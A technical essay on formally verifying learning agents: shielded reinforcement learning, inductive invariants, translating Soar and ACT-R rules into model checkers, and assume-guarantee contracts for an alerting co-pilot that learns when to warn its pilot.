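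Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when this last condition fails. They trained policies to control a car that follows another car, and ran each policy from 12,848 starting situations in which a crash was avoidable. When the simulation matched the model, the policies caused no crashes. They then shifted the relative position of the cars by two units with a probability of 5%, which the model does not allow for. The policies now crashed from between 3 and 7 starting situations, depending on the length of training, while ordinary Q-learning without the monitor crashed from more than 10,500. At a 50% probability of a shift, the monitored policies crashed from 41. The monitor was therefore still useful with an inaccurate model, but the proof no longer applied. A second monitor detects such mismatches by comparing each observed step with the model, but only after the step has happened.

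### What does not carry over to the agent

The argument covers claims about all runs, but not claims that some run exists. In the model of the alerting agent, there is a run in which the agent warns at level 1. But an agent that uses the 2012 softmax code may never do so if it first chooses silence at that level and the pilot keeps approving. A designer therefore cannot use the model to show that the agent *can* still give such a warning.

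*Simulation Preorder* (Katoen, 2007), a lecture on comparing models, gives the general rule for CTL\*, a temporal logic that distinguishes "on every run" from "on some run". If every step of one system (here, the agent) matches a step of another (the model), then formulas that use only "on every run" carry over from the model to the agent, and formulas that use only "on some run" carry over from the agent to the model. A claim that mixes the two, such as "from every state, the agent can still reach a state in which it warns", need not carry over from the model to the agent.

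If the conditions above hold, anything the agent does in a real flight must also be possible in the model. A flight log that contains a sequence the model cannot produce therefore shows that one of the conditions has failed. Logs are finite, so they can't settle questions about liveness. Baier and Katoen compare an endless loop with a program that picks any whole number and runs for that many steps. Every finite stretch of the loop looks like the beginning of a run of the program, even though the program always finishes.

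Some privacy requirements are also claims that a run exists. One example is the requirement that nobody can tell from the agent's warnings which pilot trained it. The model satisfies this requirement because any pattern of warnings at levels 1 and 2 is possible after training with either pilot. But a trained agent follows its pilot's wishes, so its warnings could easily reveal who the pilot was.

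The model cannot establish quantitative claims that depend on the agent's choices, because it assigns those choices no probabilities. Property 3 requires a warning with probability at least 0.95 at level 2, but the model permits any probability from 0 to 1. It can give only bounds that hold for every choice. In the earlier example with invented figures, the probability that an error at level 2 becomes safety-critical at the next reading lies between 0.1 and 0.3 whatever the agent has learned, but finding the actual value requires the weights.

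Liveness properties carry over if they hold on every run of the model, but many fail on at least one. For example, Property 4 requires the agent to warn eventually if the error stays at level 2, but the model includes a run in which the agent stays silent forever. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 warns with probability at least 0.05 at each reading, so the probability that it stays silent through 100 readings is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the probability that it stays silent forever is 0. To use this fact, the designer has to add a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which the agent ignores an available choice forever.

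Some of these failures can occur in the learning agent as well as in the nondeterministic model. For example, the corridor robot can pace back and forth forever because learning keeps switching its weights.

### Inductive invariants

Baier and Katoen show that the time a model checker needs to prove an invariant grows in proportion to the number of states and moves. With many variables there may be too many states to visit, and with continuous quantities such as speed there are infinitely many. The usual alternative is to find an inductive invariant, a condition J that passes three checks:

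- J holds in every initial state.
- If J holds in state s, then it also holds in every state that can follow, for every operator in C(s) and every response of the environment.
- Every state in which J holds is safe.

The system can never leave the set of states that satisfy J, by the same kind of induction as before. The second check covers every operator in C(s), so it can be done without the weights.

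A small addition to the alerting agent shows how this works and also repairs property 4. Suppose the agent keeps a count n of consecutive readings at which the error was at level 2 and the agent stayed silent. A warning or a change of range resets n to 0. A new rule prohibits silence at level 2 when n is 2. The condition n ≤ 2 is then an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, when n is 0. If n is 0 or 1, one more silence raises it to at most 2. If n is 2 and the error is still at level 2, the agent has to warn, which resets n to 0. Any three consecutive readings at level 2 therefore include at least one warning. This guarantee is stronger than property 4 and holds however learning changes the weights. However, a pilot who dislikes these warnings will keep getting them.

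The safety condition is often not inductive, so the designer has to find a stronger one that is. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control model, the gap between the cars must never fall below zero. Two cars one metre apart and closing at 20 m/s satisfy this condition, but no action can prevent a crash. The inductive invariant is that the gap is at least v²/(2A), where v is the relative speed and A is the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. When the cars are closing, this is how much the gap shrinks before braking brings v to zero.

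Suppose A is 5 m/s², speeding up increases the closing speed by 2 m/s every second, and the controller decides once a second. The cars are closing at 20 m/s, so the gap must be at least 20²/10 = 40 m. One second of speeding up would reduce the gap by 21 m and raise the closing speed to 22 m/s, which requires a gap of 48.4 m. From 100 m, this would leave 79 m, so the model permits both speeding up and braking, and the learner can choose between them. From 60 m, it would leave only 39 m, so the model permits only braking. While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds.

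The designer should also check that C(s) is never empty where J holds. Baier and Katoen's theorem assumes that every state has a successor, and they suggest adding a stop state that leads back to itself if the real system can halt. Without this, a check of completed actions alone could miss an agent that is stuck in an impasse when it should be issuing a warning. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on Fulton and Platzer's method, requires the controller to have a permitted action wherever the invariant holds, so that a fallback is always available. In the cruise-control model, braking is always permitted.

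### Forward-invariant policy classes

Control engineers call a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, use this idea to design the learner's actions. Instead of letting it command a vehicle's motors directly, they give it a finite list of feedback controllers and let it choose which one to use. Each controller is supposed to keep the vehicle inside the same safe set X. In their notation, F(x, a) is the state that follows x under action a, and the requirement is

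F(x, a) ∈ X for every x in X and every action a on the list.

If the vehicle starts in X, it then stays there under any sequence of choices. This is the second check for an inductive invariant, with the same candidate set in every state.

The example is a simulated quadcopter that flies to a given point and hovers. Each action is a vector of 14 gains, numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position, speed, yaw and so on. A neural network trained by Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each gain vector. The reward penalises tracking errors, tilting, rapid rotation, control effort and switching between gain vectors.

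The stability proof starts from one fixed gain vector k. It assumes that the errors z would die out under this vector if the target path were perfectly smooth, and that the path's fourth derivative never exceeds a bound r̄. Tsai and colleagues then construct an energy-like measure of the error, V(z) = zᵀP(k)z, and show that its rate of change is at most

−α‖z‖² + βr̄²

for positive constants α and β. When the error is large, the negative term dominates and V falls, so the vehicle cannot leave a sufficiently large region of the form V(z) ≤ ρ.

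The matrix P(k) depends on the gains, so each gain vector has its own measure V and its own invariant region. Tsai and colleagues claim that a single set X is invariant under all gain vectors, but their proof does not establish this. Two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when they alternate. Suppose controller A moves the point (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B moves it to (0, 2x). Either one alone brings any point to (0, 0) within two steps. But if they alternate from (0, 1), starting with A, the point moves to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps moving farther from the origin without limit.

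Holding each controller for at least two steps would solve the problem in this toy case. Tsai and colleagues also make the learner hold each choice for a fixed number of steps, but they say this is to avoid excessive switching, and they do not derive the number of steps from the stability proof. The guarantee would need either a hold length derived from that proof or a single measure V that works for every gain vector on the list.

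The experiments compare four policies for choosing from the same list of gain vectors. The greedy policy always takes the vector with the highest Q-value from the trained network, two others choose at random 10% or 30% of the time, and the last always chooses at random. Each policy controlled 40 simulated flights of 10 seconds.

| Policy | Average total reward | Average switches | Mean peak pitch (rad) | Worst pitch (rad) |
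|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1872.67 | 26.8 | 0.170 | 0.314 |
| 10% random | −1913.58 | 206.33 | 0.173 | 0.314 |
| 30% random | −2143.43 | 514.78 | 0.171 | 0.320 |
| Fully random | −2352.84 | 987.30 | 0.174 | 0.328 |

No flight ended unsafely or violated a monitored limit. Training clearly improved the reward and reduced switching, but the largest pitch angles barely changed, at 18 to 19 degrees for every policy. One would expect this if safety came from the list of controllers rather than from the learned choice. The random policy is the most informative test because it resembles an untrained learner. It switched almost once per time step in each 1,000-step flight, which is hard to reconcile with holding each choice for several steps unless the count treats the three axes separately.

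Forty flights without a failure are weak evidence by themselves, because the true failure rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. The case for safety at every stage of learning therefore depends on the proof, which is incomplete without the missing argument about switching.

### Guarantees that ignore what the agent has learned

One could object that these guarantees are weak, since Properties 1 and 2 would also hold for an alerting agent with random weights, or for one that had learned the opposite of what its pilot wants. The agent learns only about levels 1 and 2, where the proof does not restrict it.

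Fulton and Platzer's results show how poorly a provably safe policy can perform. After 100,000 training steps, their monitored learner caused no crashes, but it followed the car ahead at a steady distance from only 473 of the 12,848 starting situations. From the other 12,375, it braked too much, fell behind and lost track of the car. Ordinary Q-learning followed at a steady distance from 72, fell behind from 2,284 and crashed from 10,492. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner fell behind less often than the ordinary one, but their table shows the reverse. They acknowledge that their model permits a controller that always increases the gap.

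The proof covers all future weights because it uses none of them. If it relied on the weight for warning being higher than the weight for silence at level 2, a few flights with a different pilot could reverse that order, and the proof would no longer apply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) claims the same independence for its method, in which a separate component restricts the learner's actions. According to the paper, the system meets its specification during and after learning, however fast the learning converges.

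The guarantee can also change along with the policy. According to *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), earlier methods fixed a space of provably safe policies before learning began and blocked every action outside it. Its method starts from a safe but inefficient shield and repeatedly improves it by adding a neural component, training the combination, and finding a new shield that imitates the result. This makes better use of what the agent learns, but the designer has to repeat the verification as the shield changes.

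The guarantees are reliable for the reasons given in the reply, but they are not complete. Their value depends on how much of the required behaviour the designer can express as rules. Baier and Katoen note that a system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Property 1 is an exception because it requires a warning, and the rule limiting silence at level 2 also forces the agent to act. But no rule of this kind can ensure that the agent respects a pilot's wishes if nobody knew about them when the rules were written. Stronger rules also leave the agent less to learn. If the designer prohibits silence at level 2 altogether, property 3 holds with probability 1, but the agent can no longer adapt to a pilot who finds those warnings distracting.

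## Translating the rules into a model checker

The run-inclusion argument compares a learning agent with a nondeterministic model of its rules, so somebody has to build that model. For the alerting agent, with six states, this takes a few minutes on paper. A practical agent has many more rules, which test quantities such as altitude and throttle. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues automated the work with a program that translates Soar rules into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. They tried it on a Soar co-pilot for an air taxi. nuXmv represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing the states, so it can handle variables with infinitely many possible values.

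### From a Soar rule to a case expression

The co-pilot's takeoff rule proposes the operator *takeoff* if the current state is named "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9.

The translator starts by collecting the variables. In Soar's working memory, the path to the throttle reading runs from the state through the input link and the flight data. The translator replaces this path with a single variable, `state_io_throttle`. It then types each variable as an integer, a real or a symbolic constant (a word such as "vertical"). For a symbolic constant, it lists every value that appears in the rules. If the outside world can supply a value that no rule mentions, someone has to add it by hand. Each variable also holds only one value at a time, whereas working memory can hold several for the same path, as the reward link does when two approvals arrive together.

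Next, the translator sets initial values and creates two control states, *start* and *run*. In *start*, the model tests whether any rule's conditions hold, and if so it moves to *run*, where it applies the rule. Alternating between the two imitates how Soar selects an operator and then applies it.

Finally, the translator writes the moves. A Soar program groups its content by rule, but the nuXmv model groups it by variable, with one case expression for each variable's next value. Every rule that changes the variable adds a branch to that expression. The rule's conditions become the branch's guard, which must be true for the branch to apply, and its action becomes the new value. With shortened variable names, the takeoff rule turns into this:

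```
next(operator) = case
  state = run & name = takeoff & flight_mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
  TRUE : operator;
esac
```

The last branch keeps the old operator if no other guard holds. The original rule also prints the throttle value, which the translation leaves out because printing does not affect later decisions. If several rules propose operators, the translator lists the branches for operators that have a priority before the others.

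### The air-taxi case study

The co-pilot agent advises a human pilot, who makes all final decisions. In one scenario, tall buildings degrade the GPS signal. The agent detects that the GPS reading differs from those of the two other position sensors and tells the pilot, who accepts or rejects its judgement. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot aborts the landing. The agent recommends another site and gives its reasons, and the pilot accepts the site or asks for alternatives.

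The rules describe only the agent, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues added an input template to represent the aircraft and its sensors. It includes, for example, the relationship between throttle and altitude, which they took from a flight simulator. Without the template, nuXmv returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the agent had diagnosed it. Excluding the first case is clearly correct. But an intermittent fault could clear up that quickly, and a proof that excludes this possibility does not cover flights on which it happens.

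They ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario, with between 6 and 67 steps of execution per query, and 26 for the aborted landing, with between 44 and 140. The queries included:

- invariants, such as "the throttle never exceeds 1.0";
- statements that something eventually happens, such as "the altitude exceeds 10,000";
- responses to events, such as "whenever the GPS error exceeds its limit, the agent eventually marks the sensor as unreliable";
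- checks of normal operation and of contingencies.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the second kind "reachability", but in the logic they use, the formula requires every run to reach the stated condition, so it is a liveness property.

One of their templates for the last kind is surprisingly weak. As printed, it is ◇(X p → q), where X means "at the next step". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a run satisfies this formula if p is false at any point after the start. In their example, p means that a counter is at most 5, and q means that the agent is using lidar. If the aim is to switch to lidar within five steps, an agent that lets the counter reach 6 without switching still passes, because p is then false. The formula □(not using lidar → counter ≤ 5) would catch this failure if the counter starts when the fault appears. They also list templates with "until" and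 "since", so not every query of this kind need have this weakness.

Across modelling, simulation and model checking, the team recorded nine findings:

| Kind of error | Finding |
|---|---|
| Design | The agent had no response to the pilot's agreement or disagreement, which other software was handling |
| Design | The throttle rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle exceeded 1.0 |
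| Design | The agent ignored the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Design | No rule reset the "abort landing" signal after the agent had dealt with it |
| Design | The agent did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |
| Translation | The translator included Soar's "superstate" attribute, which the model did not need |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as integers that the rules used as real numbers |
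| Requirement | Misplaced parentheses changed how the agent should select the recommended sensor |
| Requirement | The requirements for the pilot had the landing choice happen one step too late |

The throttle error shows why an exhaustive search is useful, since a simulated flight may never have a throttle of exactly 0.9 at the moment that triggers the error. The researchers found the unchecked replacement sensor instead by comparing the agent with the requirements for the whole pilot-and-agent team. The agent did not represent a "recommended sensor", so its nuXmv property could only approximate the original requirement. A correct proof about the translated agent can therefore leave part of the requirement unchecked.

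### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

The integer error was the most serious of the nine for anyone relying on the results. Soar does not require programmers to declare types, so the translator has to infer them from the values it finds. It inferred the wrong type for at least one variable, apparently the air brake, and nuXmv then "proved" every property that should have failed. The team noticed because the proofs succeeded immediately.

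Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not explain how one wrong type had this effect, but the manual for NuSMV, the model checker that nuXmv extends, describes a plausible mechanism. A contradiction in the description of the moves can leave a state with no successor, and some properties then hold vacuously, because there is nothing to violate them. If a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 but the model declares it as an integer, the next value must be both an integer and equal to 0.5, so the model has no move when that rule applies. A contradictory initial value leaves the model with no initial state and therefore no runs. Every claim about all runs is then true, including both "the agent always warns" and "the agent never warns". FBK's *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019) places integers below reals in its ordering of types, so mixing the two need not cause a type error that would alert the user.

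A simple test is to ask the model checker to prove ◇ false, which states that something impossible eventually happens. This property is false in any model with at least one endless run, so if the checker proves it, the model has none. The test misses contradictions that remove only some runs, such as those in which the agent uses the air brake, so the designer also has to search for states without successors. Breaking a rule on purpose helps too. If someone deletes the alerting agent's prohibition on silence and property 1 still passes, the model is wrong.

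Translation errors that drop some of the agent's behaviour are more dangerous and harder to find than those that add behaviour. If the translator adds behaviour, the model checker may return a counterexample, which the programmer can replay in Soar to see that it is impossible. But a faulty agent may pass if the translator drops the behaviour that would reveal the fault, and then there is no counterexample to inspect. The integer error dropped behaviour, and the team found it only because its effect was so extreme. If it had removed only the runs in which one sensor fails, the results might have looked normal.

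A proof that the translation is correct would give much better grounds for trust. Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, provide one for a translation from Soar rules to timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) defines mathematically how ACT-R runs, then constructs a sound and complete translation into a rule language called Constraint Handling Rules. Roughly, this means the translation neither adds nor loses behaviour. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the original system, which is not trivial for Soar because its documentation and code can disagree, as the softmax policy showed.

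*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) addresses systems in which people and machines share control. It learns an automaton from a cognitive model instead of translating rules, computes a control strategy from the automaton, and simulates the two together. Any counterexample from the simulation leads to a correction. This avoids errors in translating individual rules, but simulation can miss rare behaviour, so the learned automaton may still omit some of the cognitive model's runs.

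### Ties between operators

The 2021 co-pilot did not learn, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work. The following analysis is based on their published algorithm but is not one of their results. It is about whether a proof from the same translator would cover an agent with learned weights.

Suppose we translate the alerting agent's two proposals at level 2, and neither operator has a priority. The branches then look like this:

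```
next(operator) = case
  state = run & error = level2 : warn;
  state = run & error = level2 : silent;
  TRUE : operator;
esac
```

According to the NuSMV documentation, a case expression takes the first branch whose condition holds. Both guards are true at level 2, so the model always chooses *warn* and never *silent*. nuXmv would therefore prove □(run ∧ level 2 → X warn), meaning that a reading at level 2 always leads to a warning at the next step. But if the agent uses an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 and has learned from a pilot who dislikes warnings, it warns with probability 0.05. A designer relying on the proof might wrongly conclude that property 3 holds with probability 1.

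If the translator wrote the two branches in the opposite order, the model would always stay silent and the same property would fail. The order has no meaning in Soar. Giving one operator a priority doesn't help, because it only determines which branch comes first, while learning can reverse the agent's preference at any time.

Two priority levels can also be too few even without learning. Suppose hand-written preferences rank operator A above B and B above C, and only A has a priority in the translation. When the rules propose only B and C, Soar selects B, but the model selects C if C's branch comes first.

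For the level 2 example, the repair is to merge the tied branches into one that offers a set of operators:

```
next(operator) in case
  state = run & error = level2 : {warn, silent};
  TRUE : {operator};
esac
```

The keyword `in` has to replace the equals sign because, according to FBK's manual, set expressions are not allowed in an equality. The model checker now checks both choices at every reading. It rejects the claim that the agent always warns at level 2, and it returns a run in which the agent stays silent.

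In a larger program, different combinations of rules may match in different states, and writing a branch for each combination soon becomes impractical. It is easier to write one line per operator. Let `can_warn` be true if *warn* is in the candidate set, and define `can_silent` in the same way:

```
(state = run ->
     (next(operator) = warn   & can_warn)
   | (next(operator) = silent & can_silent)
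   | (next(operator) = none   & !can_warn & !can_silent))
& (state != run -> next(operator) = operator)
```

This formula gives the nondeterministic model needed for the argument about runs. The value `none` marks states where the agent has no candidates. It also prevents a vacuous proof, because at least one of the three alternatives is always possible.

The value `none` also matters for impasses. Suppose the alerting agent has the mute button again, with the prohibitions written as conditions on the proposals. If the agent warns at level 2 and the pilot presses the button before the error becomes safety-critical, Soar has no operator to select. But in a case expression like the one for the takeoff rule, no guard holds, so the last branch keeps the old value, *warn*. Property 1 can then appear to hold even though the real agent is stuck. With the repaired formula, the operator becomes `none`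 and the model checker reports the failure.

This doesn't make the 2021 proofs wrong. If the co-pilot's rules never leave more than one candidate, the order of the branches makes no difference. For any agent that learns, however, the designer should check the translated model for ties before relying on a proof. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team later gave the co-pilot a learning function and proved its requirements again.

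### Translations into timed automata

Before the nuXmv translator, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had built an automatic translator from Soar to Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. It turned each Soar rule into a separate automaton with a *start* and a *run* location, and a scheduler triggered the automata whose guards were true. Uppaal's clocks can express deadlines, which suits a cockpit procedure. However, the first version of the translator covered only two of Soar's preference types.

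The test case was a co-pilot with 15 rules that assisted with takeoff and handled an engine failure on the runway. Uppaal reported that a variable had gone out of range. The agent kept running while it waited for new data by incrementing a counter that had no upper limit. In the flight simulator, something had always happened before the counter overflowed, so nobody had noticed the error.

In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues combined the Uppaal approach with reinforcement learning. An agent learned the best path through a set of checklists offline, and the system turned this path into new Soar rules. The team verified these rules before a second agent used them in operation, so the proof does not cover an agent that continues to learn in flight. Carvalho and colleagues' later method accepts rules learned by any mechanism.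 They illustrate it with a drone that loses its radio link over a city and has to choose among four contingency procedures.

Work on ACT-R began with a different purpose, to catch programming errors in the models psychologists use to test theories of human thinking. Such an error could make them reject a correct theory or accept a false one. In *But does it really do that?*, Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for deadlocks, situations in which no rule can fire although the task is unfinished. They used bounded model checking, which describes the first n steps of a run in one logical formula. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula and describe a run with an error. If there are none, the model has no such error within n steps.

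Langenfeld and colleagues' example was a model of how people reason about statements such as "a is to the left of b". The solver proved in a fraction of a second that the model cannot deadlock in its first six transitions, which are enough to process two statements, but the proof does not cover later transitions. They also checked whether the model stores the arrangement correctly for all 16 combinations of two statements, and found an error in one of them.

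Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski removed this limit in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* by translating ACT-R models into timed automata for Uppaal, although they still translated the rules by hand. They use one automaton for each rule and one for each chunk, which in ACT-R is an item in memory, unrelated to Soar's chunking. If several rules can fire, another automaton picks any one of them and Uppaal explores every choice, a treatment of ties that the Soar-to-nuXmv translator lacks. ACT-R normally chooses between the rules using learned utilities, so properties proved on all runs hold whatever those utilities are.

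The Uppaal model covers memory less completely. In ACT-R, each chunk has an activation value that depends on how often the agent has used it, and the agent cannot recall a chunk whose activation is too low. The Uppaal model assumes perfect memory, so it always finds a chunk if one matches. A real agent might forget the chunk and then have no rule that can fire, even if the model provably never deadlocks. Langenfeld and colleagues suggest that a small change to the chunk automata would add occasional forgetting. They also plan to replace the nondeterministic choices with calculated values, which would make the analysis more precise but tie the results to those values.

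To measure how the method scales, they used a model that adds two numbers by counting up, and checked that it always reaches the right answer. They ran the tests on a laptop:

| Model | Time | States |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rules, 1,000 chunks, adding 9 | 2.7 s | 165 |
| 4 rules, 500 chunks, adding 499 | 65.2 s | 14,931 |
| 4 rules, 1,000 chunks, adding 999 | 254.8 s | 29,931 |
| 1,000 rules, one for each counting fact | 11.9 s | 17,230 |
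| Spatial reasoning model, about 40 rules | 0.146 s | 701 |

Doubling both the number of chunks and the number of counting steps roughly quadruples the time, which is still manageable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report query lengths rather than running times, so a direct comparison with nuXmv is not possible.

The addition model is an easy case, however. Each extra counting step adds exactly 30 states, as expected if there is essentially only one way to count from one number to the next. A learning agent may have several operators to choose from at each decision. If there are two each time and the rules depend on the full history of choices, the model can have 2ⁿ states after n decisions, which is over a million for n = 20. If the rules ignore the history, these states merge. The model of the alerting agent, for example, has only six states however long it runs.

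## Contracts around a learning component in an alerting co-pilot

The models so far cover only the agent. The safety of a flight with a co-pilot agent also depends on the sensors and the human pilot, and combining all of them in a single model multiplies their states. An agent with 1,000 states, a pilot with 20 and three sensors with 10 each could produce 20 million combinations. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by giving each component a contract, which the designer writes to state what the component relies on from its surroundings and what it must do in return. A model checker then proves properties of the whole system from the contracts alone. A separate check has to show that each component satisfies its contract.

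### From contracts to a property of the team

Nuzzo (2024) defines a contract as a triple (V, A, G), where V is a set of variables, A the assumptions and G the guarantees. A and G are both sets of behaviours, meaning runs that give values to the variables. An implementation M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

so every behaviour of M that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees. An environment satisfies the contract if all its behaviours lie in A.

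Suppose the toy alerting agent's contract assumes that the agent receives the correct error range, and guarantees a warning in the safety-critical range and none in the normal range. The pilot's contract assumes no warnings in the normal range, and guarantees a reply one step after every warning. Together, the contracts imply that the pilot replies one step after every safety-critical reading.

Nuzzo gives the contract for two components working together as

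A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂ and G = G₁ ∩ G₂.

The formula requires each guarantee to be conditional, meaning that it counts as met whenever its own assumption fails. The terms ¬G₁ and ¬G₂ let one component meet the other's assumption. If the error ranges are correct, a behaviour either breaks the agent's guarantee, and so falls in ¬G₁, or contains no warning in the normal range, as the pilot's contract assumes. The team therefore needs only correct error ranges from outside.

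None of this uses the weights. If the nondeterministic model satisfies the agent's contract, so does the learning agent, because every run of the agent is also a run of the model. Any team property that follows from the contracts therefore still holds as the agent learns, provided the other components also satisfy theirs.

Such a proof would be worthless if the guarantees contradicted each other, because every team property follows from a G that no behaviour can satisfy, just as every property holds in a model without runs. Nuzzo calls a contract consistent if G is not empty.

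The aviation team wrote its contracts in AGREE, an extension of AADL, a standard language for describing the components of embedded systems and their connections. Loonwerks' documentation, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, describes AGREE as a model checker that tries to prove the properties of one layer of an architecture from those of its subcomponents. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, AGREE translates the model into the Lustre language and passes it to a model checker and a solver. Engineers can also run a realizability analysis, which looks for conflicts among a component's requirements.

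In the 2021 co-pilot, which did not learn, two of the contracts depended on each other. The pilot's reply depended on the agent's report about a sensor, and the agent's choice of sensor depended on the pilot's reply. This was not circular because the pilot replied to a report exactly one step after the agent judged a sensor unreliable. The agent kept the active sensor unless the pilot agreed that it was unreliable and the agent had recommended another.

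From these contracts, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved a property about bad sensors that stay in use. If the active sensor is unreliable, at least one of three things must be true:

- the pilot disagreed with the agent's judgement;
- the sensor became unreliable at this step;
- no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

To see why, suppose the second and third are false. Then the sensor was already unreliable one step ago, and a reliable alternative existed. If the sensor was active at that step, the pilot must now reply. Agreement would make the agent switch to the alternative, so the pilot must have disagreed. If the sensor was not active at that step, the agent must have switched to it on its own recommendation, which is impossible because the contract allows it to recommend only reliable sensors.

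The Soar agent did not check whether the sensors it recommended were reliable. Suppose GPS and lidar are both unreliable and the agent recommends lidar. If the pilot agrees that both are unreliable, the agent switches from one unreliable sensor to another, and the property can fail even though the proof from the contracts is correct.

The pilot's contract has a different weakness, because no contract can guarantee how a person will behave. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use it to record the behaviour they expect, which they can compare with what real pilots do in a simulator. The display can enforce some of these expectations, for example by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing.

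### Proved and learned parts of the 2025 co-pilot

The learning co-pilot of Ganeriwala and colleagues monitors GPS, lidar and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's motion. It learns separately for each sensor whether the pilot wants a warning at levels 1 and 2. The design divides the work as follows:

| Behaviour | Where the design settles it |
|---|---|
| Never judging a sensor unreliable in the normal range | Agent's contract |
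| Always judging a sensor unreliable in the safety-critical range | Agent's contract |
| Replying to an alert within a set time | Pilot's contract |
| Alerting or staying silent at levels 1 and 2 | Learned numbers |
| Effect of a reply on later alerts | Learning algorithm, outside the architecture model |

Ganeriwala and colleagues intend alerts to become more likely after the pilot agrees with one and less likely after the pilot disagrees. But they state that the architecture model does not represent this likelihood or how feedback changes it. The contracts ensure that the exchange of alert and reply takes place, which gives the agent feedback, but not that the agent learns the right thing from it.

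Soar's update rule does not always produce the intended effect. Suppose 23 approved warnings in a row have raised the toy agent's weight for warning at level 2 to 5.04. The pilot approves the next warning too, but the error then falls to level 1, where the weights are still 0. The change is

0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5.04] = −1.212,

so the weight falls to about 3.83 after an approval. Under the Boltzmann policy, the agent is now less likely to warn at level 2. This cannot happen if each training trial ends after one decision and the weights start at 0. The weights then stay between −1 and 1, so a reward of +1 never lowers them.

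A learned preference could also affect what the sensor property means. In the 2021 contracts, the judgement that a sensor is unreliable was also the alert the pilot had to answer. If the 2025 model does the same, an agent that has learned to stay silent at level 2 reports the sensor as reliable at that level. The property then holds trivially while the aircraft keeps using a sensor with a level 2 error. If the model separates the judgement from the alert, the agent could judge the sensor unreliable without alerting anyone. The property could then fail even with a perfectly attentive pilot, who would have no alert to answer.

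### A pilot who does not answer

Ganeriwala and colleagues also examined what happens when the pilot breaks the contract. They used AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model and checks the properties again. Their fault makes the pilot give a neutral response while an alert is active. Two requirements then failed. One was simply that the pilot responds. The other was the property about unreliable sensors that stay in use, for which AMASE returned this counterexample:

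| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error range of sensor 1 | level 1 | level 2 |
| Agent's judgement of sensor 1 | unreliable | unreliable |
| Pilot's response | neutral | neutral |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier | yes | yes |
| Active sensor | 1 | 1 |

The "one step earlier" values at step 0 are set by convention. They treat sensor 1 as previously reliable, so it has only just become unreliable and the property holds. The agent recommends sensor 2. At step 1 the pilot should answer but does not, and sensor 1 stays active. The property now fails because sensor 1 was already unreliable, a reliable alternative was available, and the pilot has not disagreed.

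The counterexample involves levels 1 and 2, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. In the safety-critical range, the agent must judge the sensor unreliable, but an unanswered alert could also leave the sensor in use. The agent would then have warned as property 1 requires without affecting the aircraft.

The co-pilot has a feature for this situation that can automatically switch to a reliable sensor if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. But in the counterexample, sensor 1 stays active when the pilot does not reply, as the 2021 contract requires, so the analysed model apparently omits the automatic switch. Ganeriwala and colleagues report no second AMASE run that includes the switch. Their evidence that it works comes from flight simulations without pilot input.

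It is also unclear when the switch applies. They restrict it to errors "within a safety threshold". If this means errors below the safety-critical range, the switch would cover the level 2 error in the counterexample but not the most serious errors. Elsewhere they write that the agent always alerts when an error is within the safety threshold, which must mean the safety-critical range. On that reading, the switch would not affect the counterexample.

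A switch that worked in every range would still not restore the original property unless one step of the model lasts at least five seconds. With one-second steps, an alert at second 0 would lead to a switch at second 5, and the property would be false from second 1 to second 4. The designer would need a new requirement that allows a five-second delay and a new agent contract that permits switching without the pilot's agreement. The contract should also require the agent to recheck the replacement sensor just before switching, because the sensor could have failed during the wait.

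The number of steps may not closely match real time. In the 2021 simulations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the agent repeated operations because its commands did not take effect immediately. They solved this by storing a copy of the last command until it took effect.

The learned weights can also change when the pilot does not respond to an alert. The published design rewards the agent when the pilot accepts an alert and penalizes it when the pilot rejects one, but does not specify a reward for no reply. If the toy agent receives 0 and keeps warning at level 2, each update multiplies the weight for warning by 1 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.97. After 23 unanswered warnings, the weight would be about half its original value.

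### The learning experiment

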